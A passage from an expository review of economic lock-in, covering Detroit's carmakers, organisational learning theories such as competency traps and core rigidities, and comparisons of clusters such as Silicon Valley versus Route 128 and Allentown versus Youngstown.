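Labour was also a smaller share of GM's costs than the argument implies. Direct labour, including legacy costs, made up only 10%, while purchased parts made up 70%. Paying workers $48 an hour instead of $73 would have cut total costs by about 3.4%. Saving 5% on parts would have cut them slightly more.

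Helper and Henderson add that in 2000 GM's cars sold for about $3,000 less than Toyotas or Hondas of similar size and equipment, so poor design and quality cost GM more than its pensions did. This comparison is less convincing because the two problems are connected. As another Indie Auto reader pointed out, money spent on retired workers can't go to better interiors or new machinery.

The argument about timing is stronger. Between 1980 and 1985, GM had the money to build better cars but instead spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, which was more than the combined stock market value of Toyota and Honda at the time.

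Quality can't explain the whole price gap either. Cars from NUMMI with a Toyota badge sold for over 20% more than nearly identical ones with a GM badge. That difference must have come mostly from reputation, and a poor reputation can last for years after a company has fixed the original problem.

### Weak competition, fuel prices and import limits

For much of the 1950s and 1960s, the Big Three competed mainly on styling, and their market shares hardly changed. In his review of *Wrecked*, a history of the industry by Joshua Murray and Michael Schwartz, the political scientist Gary Herrigel suggested that the companies may have failed to innovate simply because nobody forced them to. This is a serious alternative to the cluster explanation, since three companies in different cities could also have avoided competing hard. It also fits the productivity figures, which improved fastest after imports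 had taken a large share of the market.

Fuel prices explain some of the timing. Petrol was cheap in America, so large cars made sense there until the oil shocks of the 1970s. In the 1980s, Japanese cars and trucks sold there still averaged five more miles to the gallon than American ones. But fuel can't easily explain why buyers in 2000 would pay $3,000 more for a Toyota or Honda than for an American car of the same size.

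Detroit gained some protection in 1981, when the Reagan administration persuaded Japan to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. The limit later rose to 2.3 million. The economist Robert Crandall estimated that by mid-1984 the limits had raised the prices of Japanese cars by $1,500 to $2,500 and cost the country $160,000 a year for each job saved. Japanese companies invested much of their extra profit in better factories and moved into larger cars. The Big Three raised their own prices instead of trying to win back customers.

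This protection looks a little like the Ruhr's coal laws, which also relieved an old industry of pressure. However, it did not stop American carmakers from improving, as their productivity grew much faster after 1980 than before. It also encouraged Japanese companies to build cars in America. Foreign companies had one assembly plant in the country in 1979 and 13 in 1991, which made it harder to blame Japanese carmakers' success on wages in Japan.

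### Too much of a cluster or too little

Murray and Schwartz argue that early Detroit was inventive because it was concentrated, which almost reverses the usual argument about lock-in. Designers, workers and a few long-term suppliers could meet at the factory and solve problems quickly. Parts arrived when needed, and flexible machinery made it easier to change a model. Toyota later used much the same practices to beat Detroit.

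The Flint strike of 1936 showed that a few hundred workers could bring GM to a halt. Over the following decades, Detroit's carmakers made each part in at least two plants, spread the plants around the country, kept large stocks and bought from several suppliers, so that a single strike could no longer stop production. But engineers were now far from one another, and converting many distant plants to a new kind of car was slow and expensive. Murray and Schwartz conclude that Detroit failed to build good small cars in America because of this system, not because it lacked the knowledge.

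As evidence, they cite GM's attempt in the mid-1990s to introduce flexible production at plants in Ohio, Michigan and Mexico together. The project ran months late and cost about $2 billion in lost sales.

Some facts fit this account less well. Hannigan reports that parts production was still heavily concentrated around Detroit in the 1980s, although assembly had spread out. GM also eventually adopted most of Toyota's methods without gathering its factories back into one region. ITIF finds much of the account compelling but thinks it exaggerates the role of conflict between managers and workers. Dispersal probably made change more expensive, but it doesn't explain why Ford changed so much faster than GM.

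### Growing research in a shrinking industry

*Thriving innovation amidst manufacturing decline* (Hannigan, Cano-Kollmann and Mudambi, 2015), a study of Detroit's patents, found that the area became more inventive as its factories closed. Cano-Kollmann, Hannigan and colleagues first presented the study in a 2014 talk with the same title.

The version in Hannigan's thesis covers 62,517 American patents filed between 1975 and 2009 with at least one inventor in the six counties around Detroit. He used patents for engines and transport to represent the car industry's core technology. Detroit's share of US patents in these fields rose from 8% in 1975–1979 to over 18% in 2000–2004. Michigan lost 48% of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010.

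Detroit's inventors also collaborated more with people abroad. The share of the area's patents with at least one inventor outside the United States rose from about 1% to about 8% over the same period. The most common partners were Canada, which is just across the river, and Germany, which has a large car industry. The researchers argue that these connections helped keep Detroit inventive, and contrast this with Grabher's account of the Ruhr.

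The two trends occur together, but the study doesn't establish that one caused the other. Successful laboratories may attract foreign partners, and Hannigan notes that international collaboration was growing in many American industries. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, because companies patent minor improvements as well as important ones.

Detroit's inventors were moving into newer fields as well as patenting more engine technology. Computers and communications made up about 3% of the area's patents in the late 1970s and nearly 14% by the early 2000s. This shift is evidence against lock-in, although the growth in engine patents alone could be a sign of it, if engineers were perfecting a technology that others were about to abandon.

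Whether Detroit declined depends on what we measure. The Big Three lost most of their market, and many factory workers lost their jobs. The city government went bankrupt in 2013, but several surrounding counties stayed fairly prosperous, and the wider area remained a centre of car engineering. Detroit partly escaped lock-in by moving from making cars towards designing them, though this did little to help assembly workers who could not become engineers.

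### The Big Three in the 2020s

All three carmakers have survived, although Chrysler now belongs to the international group Stellantis. They built 9.9 million vehicles in the United States in 1994 and 4.6 million in 2024, when foreign companies' American factories built 4.87 million. Quality has improved, and rankings for GM's Chevrolet brand began to approach those of Toyota and Honda in 2012.

In its 2026 report, ITIF is more concerned about China, which produced over 34 million vehicles in 2025. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Chinese electric cars can cost half as much to make as European ones. Lower wages are part of the reason, but in 2024 labour cost only $744 less per vehicle in China ($597) than in the United States ($1,341). If American electric cars are at a similar disadvantage to European ones, most of the gap must come from something else, unless the price of parts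 includes a lot more labour. Executives who blamed the whole gap on cheap labour would be repeating the mistake GM's managers made in the 1970s.

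## Studies of firms: core rigidities, competency traps and shared mental models

GM took more than two decades to adopt methods that were working well in one of its own former factories. Researchers who study single companies can examine such a delay more closely than those who study whole regions, because they can often find out who proposed a change and who refused it. They have found several reasons why successful companies are slow to change. Most would apply equally to a company outside any cluster, which makes it harder to blame a cluster for its firms' slowness.

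### How experience becomes a trap

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a "competency trap", in which a firm does well enough with an inferior method to keep using it, and so never gets enough practice with a better one to make it worth using.

Suppose a workshop earns 10 each time it uses its old method. A new method would earn 6 the first time, improve by 0.8 with each use, and settle at 14 after ten uses. If the workshop compares only the next use, it will choose 10 over 6 every time and never switch. Over twenty uses, the old method earns 200 and the new one would have earned 236, though the new method's total would have been lower until the eleventh use.

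There is good evidence that practice has this effect. Levitt and March cite studies of aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War, in which the labour cost of the nth airframe roughly followed the formula C_n = C_1 × n^(−a). If a is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative output cuts the labour needed by about a fifth. If the first airframe takes 100 hours, the second takes about 80 and the fourth about 64. Similar curves fit many other products, although the rate of learning varies a lot.

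A firm ought to find this trap easier to escape than Arthur's adopters would, because it would collect the gains from later improvements itself. But it doesn't know whether the new method will improve. If there is an even chance that the method stays at 6 for ever, committing to twenty uses either gains 36 or loses 80, which is a bad bet. A firm that can stop after three uses if it sees no improvement risks only 12 for the same chance of gaining 36. A short trial is therefore worthwhile, so we still need to explain why a firm would refuse to try the new method at all.

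Levitt and March expect the trap to be weaker when the new method is much better than the old one. They add that a firm that improves quickly at the new method will soon see the benefit, but one that quickly decides which method is best may drop the new one after a couple of poor results.

Success can hide the problem, because in very good times almost any routine seems to work and managers credit whatever they happened to be doing. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning. Firms may also judge themselves by their industry's average performance. If managers in a cluster compare themselves only with their neighbours, they will not see a weakness they all share.

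Levitt and March thought whole industries and societies could fall into the same trap, and gave the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol engine as examples. Both examples are doubtful for the reasons Liebowitz and Margolis gave, so the idea has better support for firms than for industries or societies.

### Why an organisation needs slow learners

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gave a more general reason for the trap. March used "exploration" to mean searching for new possibilities and "exploitation" to mean making better use of known ones. Exploitation usually produces benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that repeats what has worked will increasingly favour exploitation.

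March then built a simulation of how an organisation and its members learn from each other. The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1. Each of the 50 members starts with a randomly assigned belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organisation has a "code", meaning its rules and accepted beliefs, which is initially neutral on every fact.

In every round, members who disagree with the code on some point adopt its view with probability p₁. The code in turn moves towards the majority view of those members who currently know more than it does. The probability of a change is

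1 − (1 − p₂)^k

where k is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it. If seven disagree and four agree, k is 3, and with p₂ at 0.5 the code changes with a probability of 87.5%.

Eventually all the members agree with the code, even where it is wrong, and learning stops. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. The final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from the members but the members learned slowly from the code. A member who adopts the code immediately usually becomes better informed, but the code can then learn nothing from that member.

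A group that mixed fast and slow learners did better than a group with the same average learning speed but no variation. The improvement came more from the slow learners but benefited the fast learners more. So each person does best by learning fast and leaving others to learn slowly and dissent.

March also tried replacing members at random with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people who left, so turnover lowered the average member's knowledge. But when members learned quickly, moderate turnover improved the code, because a newcomer was occasionally right about something everyone else had agreed on too soon. When members learned slowly, turnover made the code worse, because people left before the organisation had made much use of what they knew.

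Turnover mattered even more when the world was changing. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing each round. Without turnover, members came to agree and their beliefs then went out of date. An organisation that stopped learning when it was right about 90% of the facts would be right about only 55% fifty rounds later, hardly better than guessing. When an average of 10% of members left each round, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely.

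These newcomers helped because the organization had not chosen them for agreeing with its code. March points out that recruits who already shared the code's beliefs would be much less useful. A firm may replace a tenth of its staff every year and still learn little if all the replacements come from similar firms nearby.

Nobody in the simulation can check a belief against the world. Real managers can look at sales figures, so they can still learn after they agree. As with the network simulations, the result gives a reason to look for the effect in real organisations, but it isn't evidence that the effect occurs there.

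In a second model, March showed how becoming more reliable can make a firm less likely to lead. Suppose eleven workshops each produce work that is equally likely to score anywhere between 40 and 60. Each has a one in eleven chance of being the best. If one of them perfects its method and always scores 52, its average rises by 2, but it now comes first only when all ten rivals score below 52, which happens 0.6% of the time. Against a single rival, the same change would have raised its chances from 50% to 60%. Perfecting a known method is therefore riskiest in a crowded industry where the best firm takes most of the sales. It can still make sense for a firm that only needs to avoid coming last.

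### When a strength is also a weakness

In a 1992 article, Dorothy Leonard-Barton looked for similar problems in twenty case studies of new products and processes at five firms: Ford, Chaparral Steel, Hewlett-Packard and two companies she did not name. She argued that a firm's core capability, which sets it apart from its rivals, is also a core rigidity because it hinders new work.

As AcaWiki's *Core capabilities and core rigidities* explains, she divided a capability into skills, technical systems, managerial systems and values. A maker of fine steel knives that wants to sell ceramic ones shows how each could become an obstacle:

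- **Skills.** The firm's reputation attracts excellent metallurgists, but hardly anyone who understands ceramics.
- **Technical systems.** Its furnaces and testing equipment suit steel, and replacing them is expensive.
- **Managerial systems.** It promotes people for the output of the steel workshop, so ambitious staff avoid the ceramics project.
- **Values.** Senior staff think of a ceramic knife as a toy, and its designers struggle to get a hearing.

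The firm can't simply abandon these things, because the steel knives are paying for the project. The Open University's *Core rigidities* quotes Leonard-Barton's observation that companies, like people, "cannot be skilful at everything". On this view, rigidity is an ordinary drawback of specialising, and even a well-managed firm will have it.

Case studies of projects can show when the new work met resistance and from whom. But if every capability is also a rigidity, researchers may credit the capability when a project succeeds and blame the rigidity when it fails. The four-part division helps prevent this, since a researcher can list the unsuitable equipment or missing skills before knowing how the project turns out. That makes the division the easiest part of the idea to test, but according to Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, later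 writers have kept the term and paid little attention to the division.

### Polaroid and the profits from film

Polaroid led the world in instant photography and had plenty of skill in digital imaging. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) uses Polaroid's response to digital imaging as a case study of how managers' beliefs affect a company's ability to adapt.

Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986, according to *Technology and Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Davies that draws on the case study. By 1989 digital imaging took more than 40% of Polaroid's research and development spending, and its researchers made major breakthroughs. Yet its PDC-2000 digital camera did not go on sale until 1996, at about $3,000 to $5,000. A year later, established products still brought in more than 90% of revenue, and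 digital imaging had lost $120 million to $130 million.

Polaroid's managers believed that the company made its money from film rather than cameras, as a razor company makes its money from blades. Their experience supported this belief, since Polaroid's sales had grown by 23% a year and its profits by 17% from the late 1940s to the late 1970s. A digital camera needs no film, so to these managers it must have looked like a product that would bring in little money after the first sale.

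They also believed that long-term research led to great products, and that great products created their own market. This helps explain why they funded so much digital research but sold so little of what came from it. A competency trap would not explain this, because a firm in such a trap lacks practice with the new technology, and Polaroid had fifteen years of it.

It is less clear that the managers were wrong about profits. Kodak, the much larger film company, is the usual comparison. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that most accounts blame its failure on inertia and on underestimating the chance of technological change. But between the 1970s and the 1990s Kodak put billions of dollars into copiers, pharmaceuticals and digital photography. It had the largest share of the digital camera market in the mid-2000s and still went bankrupt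 in 2012.

An earlier move into digital cameras might therefore not have saved Polaroid. Few businesses are as profitable as one in which every customer has to keep buying film. Even so, it made little sense for Polaroid to spend most of a decade's research money on digital cameras and then delay selling them, whether or not it expected them to have a future.

### Firestone and the other tyre makers of Akron

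Polaroid's managers held back a product they knew how to make, whereas managers at Firestone, a tyre company in Akron, Ohio, responded energetically and still failed. Firestone was a leader of the American rubber industry when it faced foreign competition and new technology, above all the radial tyre that the French company Michelin had pioneered. The business historian Donald Sull found that Firestone responded by doing more of what had made it successful before.

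Sull attributes this to managers' established ways of thinking, the company's routines, and its long relationships with customers and employees. Such managers might redouble their efforts because, according to Levitt and March, supporters of a policy tend to take a failure as a sign that nobody has pursued it vigorously enough.

An energetic response can make this situation worse. Radial tyres last longer than the older kind, and if a tyre lasts twice as long, drivers need half as many replacements. A company that converts all its old factories out of loyalty will therefore end up with far too much capacity. The right response includes closing some of them, which is hardest for a company with close ties to its workers and its town.

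The history of American tyre companies suggests that they had a common problem, and gives little sign that being in Akron made it worse. Akron was home to Goodyear, Goodrich and General Tire as well as Firestone. The Japanese company Bridgestone bought Firestone in 1988, and other foreign companies bought General Tire and Goodrich's tyre business within a few years of that date. But Goodyear stayed independent, although its managers lived in the same town. Uniroyal, which had its headquarters outside Ohio, also came under foreign ownership.

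### Scottish knitwear makers and their rivals

Researchers have to study several firms at once to show that a cluster affects how managers think. In 1989, Joseph Porac, Howard Thomas and Charles Baden-Fuller published a study of Scottish knitwear makers, who saw mainly one another as rivals even though many other countries also produced knitwear. The researchers used the term "mental model" for a manager's simplified picture of the industry, including which firms belong to it.

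Managers' mental models affect what their firms do, because managers respond to the competitors they watch. *Hot Spots and Blind Spots* (Pouder and St. John, 1996) cites a study by Porac and Thomas in which retailers aimed their competitive moves mainly at shops they saw as the same kind of business.

A short list of rivals can be accurate. If people who want an expensive Scottish cashmere jumper have no interest in a cheap acrylic one, the Scottish firms are each other's main competitors. Their list becomes a blind spot only if buyers start to compare jumpers from elsewhere and the makers don't notice. To find out whether that has happened, researchers have to ask buyers what else they considered, as well as interviewing managers.

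### Hot spots and the macroculture

Pouder and St. John turned these ideas into a theory of clusters. They define a hot spot as a regional cluster of firms that compete in the same industry, start small, grow faster as a group than the rest of the industry, and need similar local resources. They divide a hot spot's history into three phases.

During origination, the cluster offers cheaper resources and easier access to investors, and new firms often spin off from old ones. Of the 31 semiconductor firms founded in Silicon Valley in the 1960s, most traced their origins to Fairchild Semiconductor. Managers know a lot about local competitors and try hard to differ from them, so the cluster accounts for a growing share of the industry's innovation.

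During convergence, rising rents and salaries erode the cost advantage, and firms' close attention to their neighbours starts to harm them. Managers can remember only so much about their competitors, and local news is the easiest to get, through new employees, the golf club and the local paper. One study found that 80% of the Silicon Valley production engineers who left a semiconductor firm went to another one nearby. In March's terms, such recruits bring few beliefs that the region's firms don't already hold.

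Over time, the beliefs of managers in the cluster converge into a macroculture, a term that Pouder and St. John take from Abrahamson and Fombrun. The macroculture grows stronger because firms that are unsure what to do copy one another, investors expect the same kind of business plan from everyone, and graduates of the local university have learned to define problems in the same way.

Managers outside the cluster also simplify, but each does so differently, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes. One may watch the largest companies, while another watches those that sell to the same customers. If each of ten managers has a 30% chance of missing a warning, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million when they rely on independent sources, but 30% when they all rely on the same one.

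Reorientation begins with a jolt, such as a new technology or a new group of competitors. Pouder and St. John expect clustered firms to notice it later than firms elsewhere because of the macroculture, and to respond more slowly because they depend on one another. A few firms change radically and survive, but the region loses its lead in the industry.

### How well the predictions hold up

Pouder and St. John set out fifteen propositions but tested none of them in the article. They illustrated the argument with Detroit and with the minicomputer makers of Route 128, who, they argued, judged themselves against neighbours with the same problems. Both regions were already in trouble when the theory appeared, so it can't be credited with predicting their troubles.

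The theory predicts that a former hot spot will lose more growth and innovation after a jolt than the rest of the industry does. Some evidence gathered for other purposes goes against this. Detroit did lose jobs and sales, but its share of American engine and transport patents grew, which is hard to reconcile with a cluster that had stopped inventing.

Silicon Valley is even stronger evidence against the theory. In 1996 Pouder and St. John listed it beside Detroit and Route 128 as a region whose growth had suffered after a jolt. They allowed that a region might recover through other industries, and the Valley did lead in newer fields. But it also remained a centre of chip design, the kind of work the theory predicted it would lose.

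Detroit's slow response to Japanese cars appears to support the prediction about delay, but Toyota had its own dense cluster of suppliers around Toyota City, so this is not a comparison between clustered and isolated firms.

The theory is also hard to disprove. Pouder and St. John accept that convergence can last indefinitely, and cite the carpet makers of Dalton, Georgia, and the furniture makers of Hickory, North Carolina, as clusters that had lasted for decades. They don't say how long a cluster takes to become vulnerable, and anyone can explain a healthy one by saying that its jolt has not come yet. The claim about managers' beliefs is easier to test. A researcher could ask managers inside and outside a cluster which competitors they watch, and see whether those inside give more similar answers.

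### Telling a slow firm from a locked-in region

A firm suffers from inertia when its own skills, routines and beliefs keep it from changing. A region is locked in when something its firms share keeps them from changing, such as their suppliers, a shortage of land or a common view of the market. Either can occur without the other. Every old firm in a town may fail to adapt, but the region can still recover if new firms take over their workers and buildings. Or a firm may be willing to change but find that nobody local will lend to it.

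Pouder and St. John's most useful suggestion is to compare clustered firms with others in the same industry. The comparison becomes more informative if it also separates old firms from new ones. Suppose researchers measured how many years firms took to adopt a new technology and got these results:

| | In the cluster | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Old firms | 10 | 8 |
| New firms | 4 | 3 |

Old firms here take five or six years longer than new ones, but being in the cluster adds only a year or two, so most of the delay comes from inertia inside firms. If new firms in the cluster had taken nine years instead of four, the region would be the more likely cause, because a new firm has no old routines to give up.

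In real clusters, former employees of the old firms start many of the new ones and may bring the old firms' habits with them, so firms founded by outsiders make a better test. Firms also move, and if the most inventive ones leave, those that remain will look slow even if the region did nothing to slow them. Researchers should therefore classify firms by where they were before the change began.

Two checks from the Detroit case also help: comparing one company's factories in different regions, and comparing companies in the same city.

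None of these comparisons works well where one company dominates a place, as Kodak did in Rochester, New York. If most local engineers have worked for the same employer, the beliefs its staff share are also the region's. The best evidence may then come from people who left the company and tried to start a different kind of business nearby, including what stopped those who failed.

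## Comparisons of clusters that declined with clusters that adapted

Researchers study the Ruhr, Detroit and Akron because they declined. But someone who looks only at declining regions can't tell which of their features caused the decline. Suppose that 80% of old industrial regions have close ties between firms, unions and councils, and that half of all regions decline, with or without such ties. A historian who studies ten declining regions will find close ties in about eight of them and may well blame the ties, even though about eight in ten thriving regions have them too.

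Hassink raised this problem in 1997, when he asked what separates good agglomerations from bad ones. Most of his colleagues studied either success or decline without comparing the two. He repeated a complaint by the geographer Michael Storper about the "innovative milieu", a popular term for a local atmosphere that encourages new ideas. The milieu was supposed to cause innovation, but people could only recognise one by the innovation that happened there. The idea of lock-in is just as circular if the only evidence for it is that a region declined.

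Hassink found the most promise in a few studies that compared regions directly. They suggested that good clusters consist of many specialised firms with links to one another, while a few large, self-sufficient companies dominate the bad ones. A region's earlier history does not reliably predict which kind it will become. Baden-Württemberg's network of specialised firms grew out of its craft tradition. In the United States, a similar network developed in Silicon Valley, which had been farmland, while large, self-sufficient companies dominated the area around Boston, which had made textiles, weapons and machine tools for generations.

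### Silicon Valley and Route 128

*Regional Advantage* (Saxenian, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to compare two American clusters, Silicon Valley and the area along Route 128, Boston's ring road. They were the leading centres of American electronics in the 1970s. Both had grown out of university research and post-war military spending, and both ran into a crisis in the early 1980s. New computer companies then revived Silicon Valley, but Route 128 did not recover in the same way.

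The Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects* reports that more than 90,000 people had high-tech jobs along Route 128 in 1970, compared with 60,000 in Silicon Valley. By 1990, Route 128 had 150,000 of these jobs and Silicon Valley had 265,000. Silicon Valley was also home to 39 of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics firms that year, while Route 128 had four.

Saxenian attributed the difference to how people and firms dealt with one another. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often, kept in touch with former colleagues and discussed technical problems with people at other companies. In a San José State University summary of her book, Wilf Corrigan, the founder of the chip company LSI Logic, describes people who thought of themselves as working for Silicon Valley rather than for any one company. Along Route 128, large companies such as Digital Equipment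 made most of what they needed in-house and kept their knowledge private. Founders there had trouble getting market information, technology and skilled staff, and had few successful examples to follow.

An open labour market lets people take an unusual idea to more than one employer. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of backing a good idea. An engineer who can't change jobs has a 20% chance of finding a backer, while one who can take the idea to five companies has a 67% chance, provided the companies judge it independently. If all five share the same outlook, moving between them hardly helps. So job changes protect a region from cognitive lock-in only if its employers disagree with one another.

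Saxenian (1996) later used the comparison in the article *Inside-Out* to show that external economies, the benefits Marshall described, don't fully explain a cluster's success. Both regions had skilled workers and suppliers close at hand, so these benefits can't explain why only one recovered quickly.

Her account of Boston doesn't fit the usual picture of lock-in, in which ties are too close. *Technological change and regional restructuring in Boston's route 128 area* argues that calling the region an industrial district was always misleading, because small firms had not been decisive there and specialised firms had no tradition of close communication. If the Ruhr suffered from too many local ties and Route 128 from too few, we can't tell which regions are at risk by counting ties.

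#### Different products

The main objection is that the two regions made different things. Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg argued in *Technology, Entrepreneurship and Path Dependence* (1999) that the technologies explain the divergence. Silicon Valley specialised in semiconductors, which went into an ever wider range of products, and each new use created openings for new firms. Route 128 specialised in minicomputers, which lost most of their market to personal computers and workstations. The four Boston companies whose troubles the Los Angeles Times listed (Digital Equipment, Wang, Prime and Data General) all made minicomputers, so one change in technology could have hurt all of them however they were organised.

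Saxenian published a reply that rejected this argument, and some facts support her. Hewlett-Packard, one of Silicon Valley's oldest firms, also made minicomputers and did well after they declined. Massachusetts had an early start in semiconductors too, and its company Transitron was one of the largest transistor makers in the 1950s. A region's products may therefore depend partly on how easily its engineers can start companies in a new field. But Hewlett-Packard's survival doesn't settle the matter, because it is a single case and the company had other products to fall back on.

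It is also unclear whether the Valley's open culture caused its success. *The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* argues that culture was as much a result as a cause, and that people in Silicon Valley learned how to behave from what had worked there. An engineer whose colleagues have left and grown rich will naturally view leaving more favorably. The law may also have made it easier to leave. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson pointed out that California refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, while Massachusetts did enforce them. If he is right, some of the apparent difference in attitudes was a difference in what employers could do when someone left.

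#### Boston's recovery

Boston's history looks more like a bad slump followed by a strong recovery than like lock-in. Kenney and von Burg date Route 128's slow growth to about 1985 to 1995, and its high-tech employment rose by about two thirds between 1970 and 1990. The Boston area has since become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

A defender of Saxenian could answer that the recovery came largely from other industries and that the old computer companies did not lead it. The Texas company Compaq bought one of them, Digital Equipment, in 1998. This answer is reasonable if her claim is about those companies, but it is weak if she means the region, because a region that replaces a dying industry with a thriving one has adapted. Boston's universities and hospitals probably mattered more to biotechnology than the habits of its computer makers did.

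### Allentown and Youngstown

A comparison is more convincing when the regions made the same product. Safford (2004) compared Allentown, Pennsylvania, with Youngstown, Ohio, in a doctoral thesis that became the book *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown*. Both were medium-sized steel cities where nearly 35% of the workforce worked in manufacturing in 1975. Both lost much of their steel industry in the following years, but only Allentown recovered.

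Safford found the pair by comparing how average wages had changed in about forty regions. Shout Youngstown (2006), a local blog that summarised his research, reports that the two cities were extreme outliers in opposite directions. In 1969 Youngstown's average wage was higher than Allentown's and the nation's. By 2001 it was lower than both and, adjusted for inflation, roughly the same as in 1975. Allentown's average wage had overtaken the national average in the mid-1980s. Allentown had moved into chemicals, electronics and other newer industries, while Youngstown still depended on cars and steel.

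#### The same advice, with different results

The cities had begun to diverge long before the mills closed. A 1952 academic study put production costs in Youngstown at about 55% above Cleveland's and 19% above Pittsburgh's. It suggested using more steel locally, attracting new industries and, if possible, making steel more cheaply. In the 1950s, business leaders in both cities commissioned consultants' reports, which made much the same recommendations for each city.

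Shout Youngstown quotes Safford's account of what happened next. Allentown's leaders acted on the advice. Bethlehem Steel, the main local employer, built a research laboratory overlooking its works and Lehigh University, hoping to move into more valuable products. Other companies' laboratories followed. In Youngstown, the banks, steel companies and unions backed a plan for the federal government to dig a canal through the city from Lake Erie to the Ohio River. Congress considered it in 1961, but railway companies and politicians from neighbouring states defeated it.

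The pattern repeated after mass layoffs began in 1977. Pennsylvania planned to set up three centres across the state where universities and businesses could work together on new technology. People in Allentown persuaded the state to add a fourth near Lehigh University, and local companies and wealthy individuals put money into an accompanying venture capital fund. In Youngstown, four proposals competed for government money. The heads of the remaining large employers took no part, and almost nothing came of the plans except a light industrial park on the site of one closed mill.

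This is unusually good evidence for two parts of the test for lock-in. The consultants' reports show that people in Youngstown knew of an alternative, and Allentown shows that a similar city could take it. Safford stresses that both cities had access to the same information, so Youngstown's leaders knew that diversifying was an option. They may have misjudged how urgent it was, which would be cognitive lock-in, or they may have preferred a plan that helped existing steel companies, which would be political lock-in. Political lock-in seems the better description, because the canal would have cut those companies' transport costs at federal expense.

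#### Who sat on which boards

Safford looked for the cause in the cities' social networks. He listed the officers and directors of all the main companies, banks, universities, churches, cultural bodies and civic groups in 1950 and 1975, then measured how much the organisations' leadership overlapped. In both cities, companies had many directors in common, and so did civic organisations. But according to Shout Youngstown, the people who ran Youngstown's companies largely ran its civic organisations too, while in Allentown they were often different people.

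This might matter in a crisis. Suppose a city has ten company directors and ten leaders of civic groups. If the same ten people hold both kinds of post, and eight lose their position or leave when the mills close, only two experienced leaders remain. If only three people hold both, the city starts with seventeen leaders. Losing eight of the ten directors still leaves at least nine, and some of them will know people outside the steel industry.

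According to Colvin (2010), in *Review of the Book Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown*, the best-connected organisation in Youngstown was the Garden Club, whose members were mostly the wives of local businessmen. It did little to help the economy recover. Allentown's Boy Scouts and a citizens' association in neighbouring Bethlehem acted as brokers between groups, bringing together people who would not otherwise have met. These connections led to the Lehigh Valley Partnership, a group of local chief executives that helped to rebuild the economy. Youngstown's elite was closer to Coleman's closed network.

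Safford traced the difference to the nineteenth century, when a single close-knit elite controlled Youngstown's steel industry and two rival groups of industrialists developed around Allentown. Hollingsworth, in *Shrinking Cities Reading Series Part III*, adds that by 2000 Youngstown's most powerful people came mainly from charities and education, whereas Allentown still had prominent business leaders in its civic life. That later difference may result from Youngstown's decline, since a city that has lost its large companies has few business leaders left.

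#### Location and the choice of cases

Colvin finds the argument convincing but has two reservations. Allentown is about 75 miles from both New York and Philadelphia, and Youngstown is about the same distance from Pittsburgh and Cleveland. Most employers looking for a site in the 1980s would have preferred to be near New York and Philadelphia, and much of south-eastern Pennsylvania was recovering at the same time as Allentown. He also doubts that the network measurements could support the argument without the interviews, because Youngstown had denser economic ties, and if it had recovered, a researcher could have credited those ties.

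Ownership may matter as much as location. The 1952 study warned that mills in Youngstown made up only a small part of the capacity of the large companies that owned them, so people outside the city might decide their future. Bethlehem Steel's head office and president were in the Allentown area. A president who lives nearby has personal reasons to put a laboratory there and sit on local committees, however the city's networks are structured.

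Choosing the two most extreme regions also probably makes the effect of networks look larger than it is, because extreme results usually have several causes that happen to act in the same direction. The regions in between would be a better test. If overlapping boards do harm, cities with a moderate overlap should on average have done better than Youngstown and worse than Allentown.

Safford also studied a second pair of cities, Akron, which made tyres, and Rochester, the home of Kodak. *Searching for Silicon Valley in the Rust Belt* (Safford 2004) found that Rochester did better at rebuilding its network of researchers and producing innovative companies. Safford credits a "forum" approach, in which local bodies gave people many different chances to work together. The second pair strengthens the evidence, but Kodak's engineers knew a good deal about optics and electronics, which were more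 useful in the new industries than most of what tyre makers knew.

### San Francisco and Los Angeles

Storper later compared the San Francisco Bay Area with greater Los Angeles in *The Rise and Fall of Urban Economies* (2015), written with Thomas Kemeny, Naji Makarem and Taner Osman. The book examines why the Bay Area pulled so far ahead. Incomes in the two regions were similar in 1970, and a forecaster might well have expected Los Angeles to do better, because it was bigger and had a huge aerospace industry. The regions shared a state government and much of the same law, including California's rules on changing employers, so this comparison avoids some of the problems of comparing California with Massachusetts.

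Costs don't explain the result, since land and housing were more expensive in the Bay Area, which should have sent employers south. Storper and his colleagues attribute much of the result to what each region specialised in. They argue that the Bay Area kept moving into better-paid work partly because its leaders held different beliefs. Business and planning organisations there came to see their region as a place for highly skilled, highly paid work, while those in Los Angeles put more emphasis on ports, warehouses and keeping costs down for manufacturers. Bay Area business leaders were also better connected across industries, and engineers there were freer to try new ways of organising a company.

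Well-connected leaders helped the Bay Area and appear to have harmed Youngstown, so the Bay Area result seems to contradict Safford's. But Youngstown's leaders all depended on steel, whereas the Bay Area's network connected people from different industries. A region's ability to adapt may depend on how many kinds of work its leaders know about, and a dense network can include many kinds or only one.

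The evidence on beliefs has the same weakness as the evidence on Silicon Valley's culture. Los Angeles lost many well-paid aerospace jobs when military spending fell, while its ports were growing. Its planners may have talked about ports because they could see jobs there, in which case their beliefs followed the economy. To show that beliefs came first, a researcher would need to show that the two regions' leaders disagreed while their regions still had similar opportunities, and that this disagreement changed what got built or funded.

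### How the industry and the state change the result

These American comparisons are of little use for judging the role of national governments, because both regions in each pair had the same one. Hassink's studies of textile regions help here. Textile production usually involves many smaller firms and needs less land and capital than coal or steel, so no single employer can easily control a whole region. If the structure of an industry affects lock-in, textile regions should be able to change more easily than coal or steel regions.

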